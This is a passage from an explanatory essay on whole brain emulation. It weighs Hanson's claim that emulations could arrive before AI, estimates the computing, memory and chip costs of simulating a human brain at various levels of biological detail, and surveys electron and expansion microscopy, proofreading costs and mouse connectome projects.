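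People building emulations can use training too, for instance to fit a cell model to recordings, but they first have to make the recordings in living tissue, one cell type at a time. Even complete success with cell models would leave a second weakness in Hanson's comparison, which assumes that scanning gets easier as cells get easier to model. That is true only up to a point, because if every neuron were as simple as a light switch, scanners would still have to trace every one and find all its synapses.

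### What remains of the case

Hanson argues fairly convincingly that emulation is possible. A worker's brain has to tolerate much disturbance, an employer needs only a competent substitute, and nobody has shown that cells are too complex to model. The porting analogy also holds if the builders can find out which signals matter.

The claim that emulation would come first now depends on the condition in a section heading of the 1994 essay, "If A.I. Is Hard". Something would have to stop AI before it could do most human work, or delay it for a long time. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* discusses one such possibility, a worldwide moratorium on AI until emulation matures, but calls it unlikely. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes grants that emulation could come first if a huge and perfectly secret project had unlimited time before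 any other general AI appeared. Emulation would at least get a start in a less extreme case Byrnes considers, where a radical advance in brain mapping produces a complete human connectome before anyone understands the brain well enough to build brain-like AI.

Hanson has slowly become less confident that emulation will come first. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated contribution to a survey of experts, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, gives a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. Hanson was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, mainly because AI earned a tiny share of world income and that share was rising very slowly. Hanson still thought emulation "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first. This is a much weaker claim than the earlier one that ems would win even if they took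 centuries.

By about 2026, in an interview for Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson said that emulation was "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", though it had "a substantial chance" of being the first to reach human level. Hanson also now expects emulations later than before, because of cultural change rather than anything about cell models or language models. Hanson thinks that the world's many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, so harmful changes in values no longer get weeded out, and that civilisation will probably peak and decline before emulations arrive. Such a decline would delay chip factories as well as brain scanners, so it gives no reason to expect emulation to come first.

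## Choosing how much biology to simulate and pricing the result

Hanson may be right that a brain cell's signals depend on only a small part of its physics, but researchers still have to decide which part to model. Every later cost follows from that decision, because it determines what the microscopes must record, how many numbers have to be fitted for each cell, and how large a computer the model needs.

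### From averaged activity to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the levels of detail from 1 to 11. The first two describe the brain by its functions or its large regions and don't copy any individual's wiring. The last would track quantum states, and they give no estimate for it. The table gives their figures for the other eight, for a human brain running in real time. Computing speed is in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. The last column divides that speed by 67 trillion FLOP/s, roughly how fast an Nvidia H100 AI chip can do the kind of arithmetic brain models need.

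| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | H100 chips for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 15 |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire, and the state of their synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 150 million |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 1 million | 150 billion |
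| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 10 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 8 | How proteins fit together into working complexes | 10^27 | 100 million | 15 trillion |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell | 10^30 | 1 billion | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| 10 | Positions and movements of single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^29 |

These are order-of-magnitude guesses from 2008, and the level 4 figure of 10^18 looks like a mistake. Its inputs are 10^15 connections, ten operations each and a thousand steps a second, which multiply to 10^19.

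The usual choice at level 4 is a point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape. The simplest version, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, is the threshold neuron described earlier, with a single voltage that leaks away between inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running it takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. It can't reproduce bursts of spikes, but a slightly richer model with two variables can.

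Level 5 adds the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which were derived from experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre. They track how sodium and potassium channels open and close, and they reproduce the shape of real spikes. Solving them takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Modellers can apply them to the whole cell or to each of many compartments, which lets the voltage differ between branches.

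Emulation is possible only if builders can ignore the detail below some level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and it is close to Hanson's decoupling. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following its atoms, but they have no such shortcut for a turbulent fluid. If the brain resembled the fluid at every scale, emulation would be infeasible. Experimenters have influenced animals' decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can affect behavior. That result is evidence against level 3, which averages neurons together, but it provides little evidence about whether builders must simulate anything smaller than a neuron.

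The consensus in an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about cruder models, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9 until researchers learned what they could leave out. Even the consensus range is wide, because level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene told Muehlhauser that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. The interview, *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), was published by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. Koene said the roadmap did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out an unknown system's rules from its inputs and outputs. He thought solving that problem would settle how much biology to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues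 also regard the choice of level as a question for experiment.

### Five disputed ingredients

The branches that receive a neuron's signals can produce local spikes of their own when several inputs arrive together, which lets one neuron respond to particular combinations of inputs. A point neuron can't do this, so there is a good case for including branches. But a model may need only a few compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five are enough in many situations, although some models use thousands. The roadmap's level 5 costs so much mainly because it assumes 10^15 compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron.

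Receptor types affect both the strength of a signal's effect and how long it lasts. One type, the NMDA receptor, passes much more current when the neuron's voltage is already raised, so the same signal can have different effects at different moments. Even the simplified human-scale simulations run so far include four receptor types. Finding out which receptors each synapse has is harder than simulating them. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on mouse cortex in which a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. Size could therefore replace some of the missing chemical data, though it doesn't identify the receptors.

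The earlier evidence from roundworms and drugs makes neuromodulators hard to leave out. Many of them are neuropeptides, short protein-like chains that come in hundreds of kinds. Neurons have no specific mechanism for clearing neuropeptides, so the effects can last for a whole episode of behaviour. Roundworms that lack particular neuropeptides behave abnormally, and in fruit flies neuropeptides regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. It is still unclear how much they contribute to the brain's information processing overall. Simulating them would probably add little computing, because they change slowly and act on many cells at once, but discovering what each one does to each type of neuron would be expensive.

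Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. They insulate axons, supply neurons with nutrients and clear neurotransmitter from synapses. A modeller can account for much of this steady upkeep in the equations for neurons and synapses. But glia also influence neurons' activity to some extent, and there is little evidence on how much that matters. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the question open in their definition of a minimal emulation, which includes diverse cell types, "possibly including non-neuronal cells".

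Gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, are easy to model because the current depends mainly on the voltage difference between the two cells. Leaving them out would save little computation, and nobody knows how much it would harm an emulation. The main shortcut for reducing computation is to skip synapses while they are inactive. Gap junctions complicate this because they can carry current even when neither cell is firing.

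Researchers could test each ingredient by modelling the same small brain with and without it and comparing both models with the living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and flies, by collecting as much detail as possible on them and then finding out which details a model can do without.

### Does a model have to follow every molecule?

In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones argues that builders would have to go almost to the bottom of the table. Much like Lee, he starts from the point that the brain, unlike a computer, was not designed. The parts of a phone's processor switch cleanly between states, so engineers can simulate it without following its electrons. Jones sees no reason to expect a level in the brain that can be simulated without the detail beneath it, because the brain's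 signals keep altering the machinery that carries them.

Jones then notes that ion channels, neurotransmitter release, receptors and the strengthening of synapses all rely on proteins that change shape in response to their surroundings. An amoeba processes information this way without any neurons. Jones concludes that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule, so a true simulation of a brain would have to work at that scale.

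If this is right, no foreseeable computer could run an emulation. Simulations that follow individual atoms typically cover trillionths to billionths of a second, or a few microseconds on the fastest machines, but many important processes take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

The argument is weakest where it infers what a model has to track from what molecules do. A gas's pressure comes entirely from its molecules, but we can predict it without tracking each one, even though nobody designed gases to make this possible. Similarly, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations track the fraction of ion channels that are open instead of the state of each channel. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model might also replace individual molecules with concentrations, or a synapse's detailed chemistry with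 a simple rule for its effects.

Jones also stresses that molecular events are random, but this makes exact tracking less necessary. Water constantly jostles the brain's molecules, so the brain can hardly depend on the precise position of each one, and Jones accepts that a program could supply the randomness with a random-number generator. Jones also requires the simulation to predict a particular person's behaviour well enough to convince an observer that it has captured that person's identity, which is a stricter standard than an employer's.

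The argument is stronger for learning. The equations for a synapse contain numbers that vary from one synapse to the next and change with use. Jones points out that without a molecular account of those changes, researchers would have to measure the numbers at every synapse. Molecular simulations may therefore help researchers find the learning rules, even if the finished emulation doesn't simulate molecules.

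### How many chips would one human emulation need?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two models of the human brain. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with repeated use. Both omit neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes in synapses, so both are frozen emulations.

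A 2026 memo about emulation and AI, posted on a web forum, takes the detailed model's cost per cell and per synapse from the report's data repository and multiplies:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. At 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s per H100, that would take about 200,000 chips.

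The 2025 report makes the task look easier by comparing it with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by the AI company xAI, which can theoretically exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. But an H100 reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, dense grids of numbers, as conventional AI does. A brain model's arithmetic is scattered and irregular, so the memo uses the chip's slower general-purpose speed. At that speed, 100,000 chips would supply about half the computing speed the emulation needs.

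The memo's figures are rough, and its author says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the work on the appendices, which contain the detailed chip calculations. The multiplication is correct, and the compute per neuron fits the range of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues give for mouse neurons. The number of synapses is much less certain. The same report estimates that the human brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion, with about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone, so the memo's 170 trillion leaves almost none for the rest of the brain. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the emulation would need about 1.2 million chips.

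### Why memory becomes the limit

Even 200,000 chips would not be enough for an ordinary simulation, which updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. The computer has to fetch the synapse's stored state for each update, and the memo estimates that moving that much data would take about 9 million H100s.

Almost all of those updates are unnecessary, because neurons fire only a few times a second on average. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the computer can calculate its current value in one step. By the memo's count, this takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 per second for constant updating. If each synapse receives one spike a second, the computing needed for synapses falls 800-fold.

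The neurons still need constant updating, so the total falls only to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues say that event-driven methods would cut the detailed model's needs by several orders of magnitude, but with the memo's cell and synapse counts, the saving can't exceed about 47-fold, because the neurons still need the same amount of computation. If simulating the branches in more detail took 100 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would require nearly 90,000 chips.

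Skipping an idle synapse saves arithmetic but not memory, since the computer must keep the synapse's state ready for the next spike. The memo's estimate for a model that can learn is 32 bytes per synapse, or about 5 petabytes in total (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing some numbers less precisely reduces this to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would fill roughly 40,000 of them.

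The memo's lower estimates of 20,000 and 10,000 chips depend on also deleting the weakest synapses, which would cut the memory needed to 2 petabytes and 1 petabyte respectively. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after this pruning.

The memo also gives too little weight to the problem of moving data. It assumes that each spike reaching a synapse makes a chip read and rewrite 64 bytes. If each neuron fires once a second, the whole brain requires 11 petabytes a second. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second, but the memo puts the speed for scattered data at only 10% to 30% of that. On these assumptions, an unpruned model needs 12,000 to 36,000 chips just to move the data, and three times as many if neurons fire three times a second. The central estimate of 20,000 chips is therefore optimistic.

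Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the links between chips are the main hardware limits for emulating mammal brains. Newer chips ease the memory limit. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes, though each would cost more to rent than an older chip.

### The largest simulations so far

Nobody has run anything like the detailed model at human scale. The largest simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues describe use point neurons, with connections generated from statistical rules because no human connectome exists.

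Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The cerebellum is a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer. During a simulated eye reflex, one type of cell fired at rates similar to those recorded in animals.

Lu and colleagues simulated a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on about 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated the connections from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired, so simulating an eight-hour working day would take 22 to 40 days. Each chip had only a fifth of an H100's memory, but the model was also much simpler than the one the memo prices, with fewer than a third as many synapses.

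### What an hour of emulated work would cost

Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation running at human speed on 20,000 chips would cost 200 times as much, even if the scan and the model were free. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $80 million.

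Running the emulation faster would reduce the cost of each hour's work, because the operators need the chips' memory at any speed. But all the chips must exchange results at every tenth-of-a-millisecond step, so the practical limit is about five times human speed, according to the memo. At that speed, an hour's work would cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's wage.

There would also be too few chips. The memo cites a forecast that the world's AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that would be enough to run only 2,000 emulations.

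AI is far cheaper than emulation. Developers charge for it by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At the memo's prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens, a 2,000-word document costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulated writer who took three hours over it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. A usable AI document may need several drafts and a person to check them, but these would close very little of the gap. AI prices are also falling.

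### Matching the brain's abilities without copying it

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, by any method. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates based on modeling only the mechanisms that matter for tasks, which suggested that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough. Other estimates scaled up from the retina and visual cortex, whose functions artificial systems can partly reproduce, or set an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the physical limits of computing.

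Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. The 10^15 figure is 14,000 times lower than the detailed emulation's 1.4 × 10^19 and about 300 times lower than the event-driven total. At the H100's general-purpose speed, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 15 chips and costs $30 an hour. Software that relied on dense multiplication, as conventional AI does, might need only one chip, at $2 an hour.

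These prices assume enough memory, fast enough links between chips and, above all, the right software, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard to create. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, also noted that the choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. The figure therefore cannot be used to predict when capable AI will arrive, but it suggests that most of an emulation's computing reproduces biological detail that the brain's abilities may not require. An emulator has to simulate that detail until someone finds out which parts can be left out.

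Training a smaller conventional network on the emulation's activity, a process called distillation, could reduce the cost. The memo's author guesses that this could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but doubts that it could capture how their thoughts and memories develop over months. Distillation also needs a working emulation to learn from, so it can't make the first one cheaper.

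## Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

Lu and colleagues had to estimate the wiring of their simulated human brain because nobody has mapped a real one synapse by synapse. Such a map needs extremely sharp images of a very large object. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres across. Yet some axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually want an image point every 10 to 20 nanometres in each direction.

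### From fixed tissue to a wiring diagram

Every complete connectome so far has come from electron microscopy. Technicians pump preservative chemicals through the animal's blood vessels as it dies to fix the cells in place. They remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal so that the cell membranes stand out. A diamond knife then cuts the tissue into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, and a microscope images each slice with a beam of electrons.

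Software has to line up these pictures. If two neighbouring pictures are slightly out of line, a thin axon in one can seem to continue as a different axon in the next. Neural networks then assign each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, to a cell and mark the synapses. Sometimes they break one neuron into pieces (a split error) or join parts of different neurons (a merge error), and proofreaders have to correct both.

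Even rare mistakes matter because neurons are so long. A one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. If the software is equally likely to lose the axon at every image, it can make only about two mistakes per million images to have a 90% chance of reaching the end.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that its fine detail is visible under a light microscope. Technicians soak a fixed slice, typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick, in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They then loosen the links between proteins and add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the tissue apart in all directions. Further rounds of gel can expand the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original size in each dimension. Dyes then show the overall structure, and antibodies mark chosen molecules. One 24-fold version takes four to five days from fixing to imaging. The images then need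 the same alignment, tracing and proofreading as electron microscope images.

### Why nobody can scan a living brain this finely

Electron microscopy requires slices far thinner than a cell, and expansion pulls the cell's molecules apart, so both methods destroy the brain. Light microscopes can image living neurons, but without expansion they can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres sideways or 550 nanometres in depth. Brain tissue also scatters light, so they can image single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. MRI can image the whole brain but can't distinguish single neurons, let alone synapses.

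X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, and Bosch and colleagues have used them to resolve individual synapses. But images that sharp require a dose of radiation that damages tissue, so the team used frozen samples in a radiation-resistant resin. X-rays could eventually compete with the other methods for scanning dead brains. At present, they generally require a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and demand for time on these machines far exceeds supply.

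A living brain would also change during the scan, whereas fixed tissue can last for years. Imaging a cubic millimetre of human cortex took one team 326 days, long enough for a living brain to grow and prune many synapses.

### Electron images compared with expanded tissue

Collins, Huffman and Koene compared the two methods for mouse and human brains in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2025). They judged electron microscopy the most reliable way to image a mouse brain soon, but thought a competitive expansion method was likely in the fairly near future. Huffman works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops expansion methods, so the paper's optimism about them isn't entirely impartial.

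Electron images are sharper than light-microscope images of expanded tissue. In the largest electron-imaged samples, the image points are 4 nanometres apart within a slice and 33 to 40 nanometres apart between slices. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), the leading expansion method for tracing, resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth after expanding the tissue roughly 16-fold. Tavakoli and colleagues, who published LICONN in 2025, used it to trace neurons in a small piece of mouse cortex about as accurately as others do from electron images.

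Expansion is much better at showing molecules, including the receptors that electron images can't tell apart. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies to mark proteins at each synapse and tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also marked gap junctions, but only in astrocytes, a type of glial cell. Gap junctions between neurons are mostly made of a different protein, so marking them requires another antibody. Kang and colleagues imaged more than 20 proteins in one sample by staining it repeatedly. But *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reported that no connectome with molecular labels existed yet.

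The two methods also fail differently. Slices for electron microscopy can tear, fold, warp or go missing, and the stain may be uneven. One lost slice leaves a gap of 30 to 40 nanometres in every axon that crosses it. Software may be able to bridge that gap, but if several slices in a row are missing, it may be impossible to tell which axon ends belong together.

An expanded gel can stretch unevenly over long distances or break in handling, and patchy staining can hide the boundaries between cells. A human brain enlarged 24 times would be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up before or after expansion, and they could lose axons at every cut.

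### How many microscopes would a brain need?

A scope-year is one microscope running continuously for one year. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels if each voxel is 10 nanometres across. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Sample changes and other stoppages reduce the long-run average to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million voxels a second, the mouse brain takes

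5 × 10^17 ÷ (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds,

which is about 80 scope-years, or four years for twenty microscopes. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 scope-years.

Tavakoli and colleagues used LICONN to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in 6.5 hours. A microscope running continuously at this pace would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. But they used a standard microscope not designed for speed. ExA-SPIM, a light microscope designed for large samples, records 946 million voxels a second, compared with 17 million for LICONN. Optics 56 times faster would reduce the human scan to about 16,000 microscope-years.

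| Method | Basis for the speed | Mouse brain (scope-years) | Human brain (scope-years) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Customised single-beam electron microscope | Measured on 1 mm³ | 1,500 | 3.6 million |
| 61-beam electron microscope | Measured on 1 mm³ | 438 | 1.05 million |
| Electron microscope with a steerable beam | Projected, running 65% of the time | 200 | 490,000 |
| 91-beam electron microscope | Calculated at 200 million voxels a second | 80 | 190,000 |
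| LICONN with present optics | Measured on 0.001 mm³ | 370 | 900,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | Hypothetical | 7 | 16,000 |

The estimate of 80 scope-years is probably too low. It uses the top of the range for average speed and assumes no rescanning or waiting for slices. The 61-beam microscope needed more than five times as long per cubic millimetre. Its voxels were about half as large and it had fewer beams, which together explain nearly a threefold difference, leaving a factor of two unexplained. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the 91-beam machines, or 200 to 250 scope-years.

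Collins and colleagues' estimate for the steerable-beam microscope, about 140 scope-years for a mouse brain, also needs correcting because it seems to leave out the downtime the microscope's builders expected. The builders expected four microscopes to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, which works out at about 200 scope-years for a mouse brain. At $500,000 each, 200 microscopes would cost $100 million and could image a mouse brain in about a year. They would need more than 2,400 years to image a human brain.

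The estimate of 16,000 scope-years depends on a microscope that doesn't exist. ExA-SPIM is fast but not sharp enough. It resolves 250 by 750 nanometres in tissue expanded fourfold. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would improve this to about 62 by 188 nanometres, still three to four times coarser than LICONN. ExA-SPIM's developers are working on a new lens that should narrow the gap. The estimate also covers only one pass through the tissue. If additional molecular labels required five passes, the total would be 80,000 scope-years.

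Expansion microscopy could still cost far less. To scan a human brain in five years, an electron microscopy project would need about 38,000 microscopes, costing about $150 billion at $4 million each, the price of the 61-beam model. An expansion microscopy project with the hypothetical fast optics would need 3,200 microscopes, costing $560 million to $800 million at ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each.

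Neither sum includes preparing the tissue. An automated machine can collect more than 4,000 ultrathin slices a day, each about a square millimetre, but it would need 8.6 years for a mouse brain. A human brain would take about 20,000 years, although larger slices would shorten that. Expanding a human brain 16-fold in each dimension would produce nearly five cubic metres of fragile gel.

Storing the images is less of a problem. Collins and colleagues calculate that raw images of a human brain with 18-nanometre voxels would fill 206 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), or $2.3 billion worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. Voxels of 10 nanometres would take almost six times as much space. But Li and colleagues have compressed electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to trace. Compressing the whole brain's images that much would cut the cost of disks to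 about $100 million, even with the smaller voxels.

### Tracing a cubic millimetre

Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the largest human sample in 2024, about a cubic millimetre from the temporal lobe, on the side of the brain. The piece, which took 326 days to image, is less than a millionth of a human brain. Proofreaders had finished only 104 of its about 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025.

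The sample also contained unexpected knots of axons, which the researchers named axon whorls. In Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*, the study's co-senior author Viren Jain said that their function and cause were unknown. Such structures complicate automatic tracing because a program trained on typical neurons might mistake a real whorl for an error.

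The main mouse dataset is MICrONS, which covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and includes recordings of the same animal's brain activity. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has marked 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 axons. Correcting only the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron with a large and intricate axon, takes about 40 hours. That costs $400 at $10 an hour, and a commercial service may charge a laboratory $500 to $1,000.

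Fly neurons take much less time to proofread. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the paper on the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, reports that 29 proofreaders spent about 44 person-years on the work over three years. The map covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a September 2026 press release. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is about half an hour per neuron. A mouse pyramidal cell takes roughly 75 times as long.

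These hours explain the discouraging estimate that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published in 2023. According to Schons, Wellcome expected imaging a mouse brain to cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and the whole project could take 17 years. Proofreading would therefore make up at least 95% of the combined cost.

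### Automated proofreading in 2025 and 2026

The largest reported improvement came from PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google Research released in May 2025. It generates many possible ways to join fragments into a neuron, and a second network rejects shapes that look biologically implausible. With PATHFINDER, a proofreader working on high-quality electron microscope images of mouse cortex could correct up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as in earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

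Schons puts the new rate at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, as the comparison with manual work implies, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour, or $220 million at $30. That is about as much as Wellcome expected imaging to cost. The main uncertainty is whether the improvement holds for other brain regions and for images with more defects.

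At the same rate, a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for nine million people. PATHFINDER makes a mouse connectome affordable for a large research programme, but a human one would need nearly full automation.

Past corrections can help achieve this, because a program can learn from each one. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on corrections that people had made in earlier projects. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) assembled 716,485 expert decisions on both split and merge errors from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly datasets. They trained one vision model on all of these decisions, using the neurons' three-dimensional shapes together with the electron images, and it matched human accuracy across several species.

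That result removes a good reason to doubt that computers can do the work. But it isn't enough to produce a finished connectome, because a program must also find the places that need a decision, and a model as accurate as a person will still make mistakes. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025), which describes software for cubic-millimetre samples, says that large connectomes still need proofreading after automatic tracing.

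Proofreaders may also be able to stop earlier. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) found that simple measures of the whole network settle towards stable values as proofreaders make more corrections. A team can use these measures to judge its progress without knowing the correct map. Stopping early should save a lot of money in studies of a brain's general organisation. A team building an emulation has less room to stop early, because a network can have the right overall statistics while individual neurons connect to the wrong partners.

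E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by labelling the neurons. It uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 proteins. After expanding the tissue, researchers stain for each protein and read the combination as a barcode. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if hundreds of micrometres of tissue between them are missing. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

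For a complete map, barcodes have to reach nearly every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5% to 20% of the brain's cells after injection into the bloodstream. The cells also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need the treatment before death. PATHFINDER needs no such preparation, so it is the more practical route for a human brain.

### The cost per neuron and the race to map a mouse

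The worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on flies and young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold reduction in roughly 40 years. Mouse neurons still cost far more, about $1,000 each for proofreading alone. For a whole-brain map to cost about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

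An 84-fold saving would cut the $1,000 to about $12, so the mouse target now looks attainable. The human target is a thousand times lower. Scanning alone could prevent anyone from reaching it, because the electron microscopes for a five-year human scan would cost nearly $2 per neuron. The hypothetical fast expansion microscopes would cut that to just under one cent, but still leave almost nothing for chemistry, labour or tracing.

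Schons argues that expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and the first human one about $100 billion. The higher mouse figure is easier to believe, because nobody has yet combined the three methods at scale.

In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which promised $150 million over five years to 11 projects meant to demonstrate work at that scale. It aimed to scan a few per cent of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Two teams led from Harvard planned to image 10 cubic millimetres around the mouse hippocampus, ten times the volume of MICrONS. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard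 cuts* reported that both teams lost their federal money in 2025, when the US government cut Harvard's funding. Ila Fiete, one of the investigators, described the project as a "technical proof of principle" for mapping the whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote later that year that the technical work seemed to be continuing without the NIH.

A separate project led by the Allen Institute aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of connected mouse brain regions with two 91-beam microscopes. The NIH has also reissued a call for proposals, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. NJIT's notice of the call, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, still describes the programme as a ten-year effort.

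Expansion cannot yet handle a whole brain. One project aims to expand a piece larger than one cubic millimetre, about ten times the current size limit, 16-fold at LICONN's resolution, according to a grant summary on HigherGov, a database of US government awards. A mouse brain would make about 500 one-cubic-millimetre pieces, and a human brain about 1.2 million.

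## Modelling how brain cells respond and learn

A connectome can't run as a brain until its builders add equations for when each neuron fires, how quickly its synapses weaken with repeated use, and what lasting changes a day's work makes to them. Researchers have tested the equations for firing far more thoroughly than those for lasting change.

### From milliseconds to seconds

The leaky integrate-and-fire model has one equation:

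τ × dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. E is the resting voltage, to which V returns when there is no input. I is the incoming current, and the resistance R sets how far a given current moves V. The time constant τ sets how slowly V responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to E.

Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady current that would eventually raise V by 20 millivolts makes the neuron fire every 28 milliseconds, or about 36 times a second. If R is 30% lower, the same current raises V by only 14 millivolts, so the neuron never fires, even though the connectome is the same.

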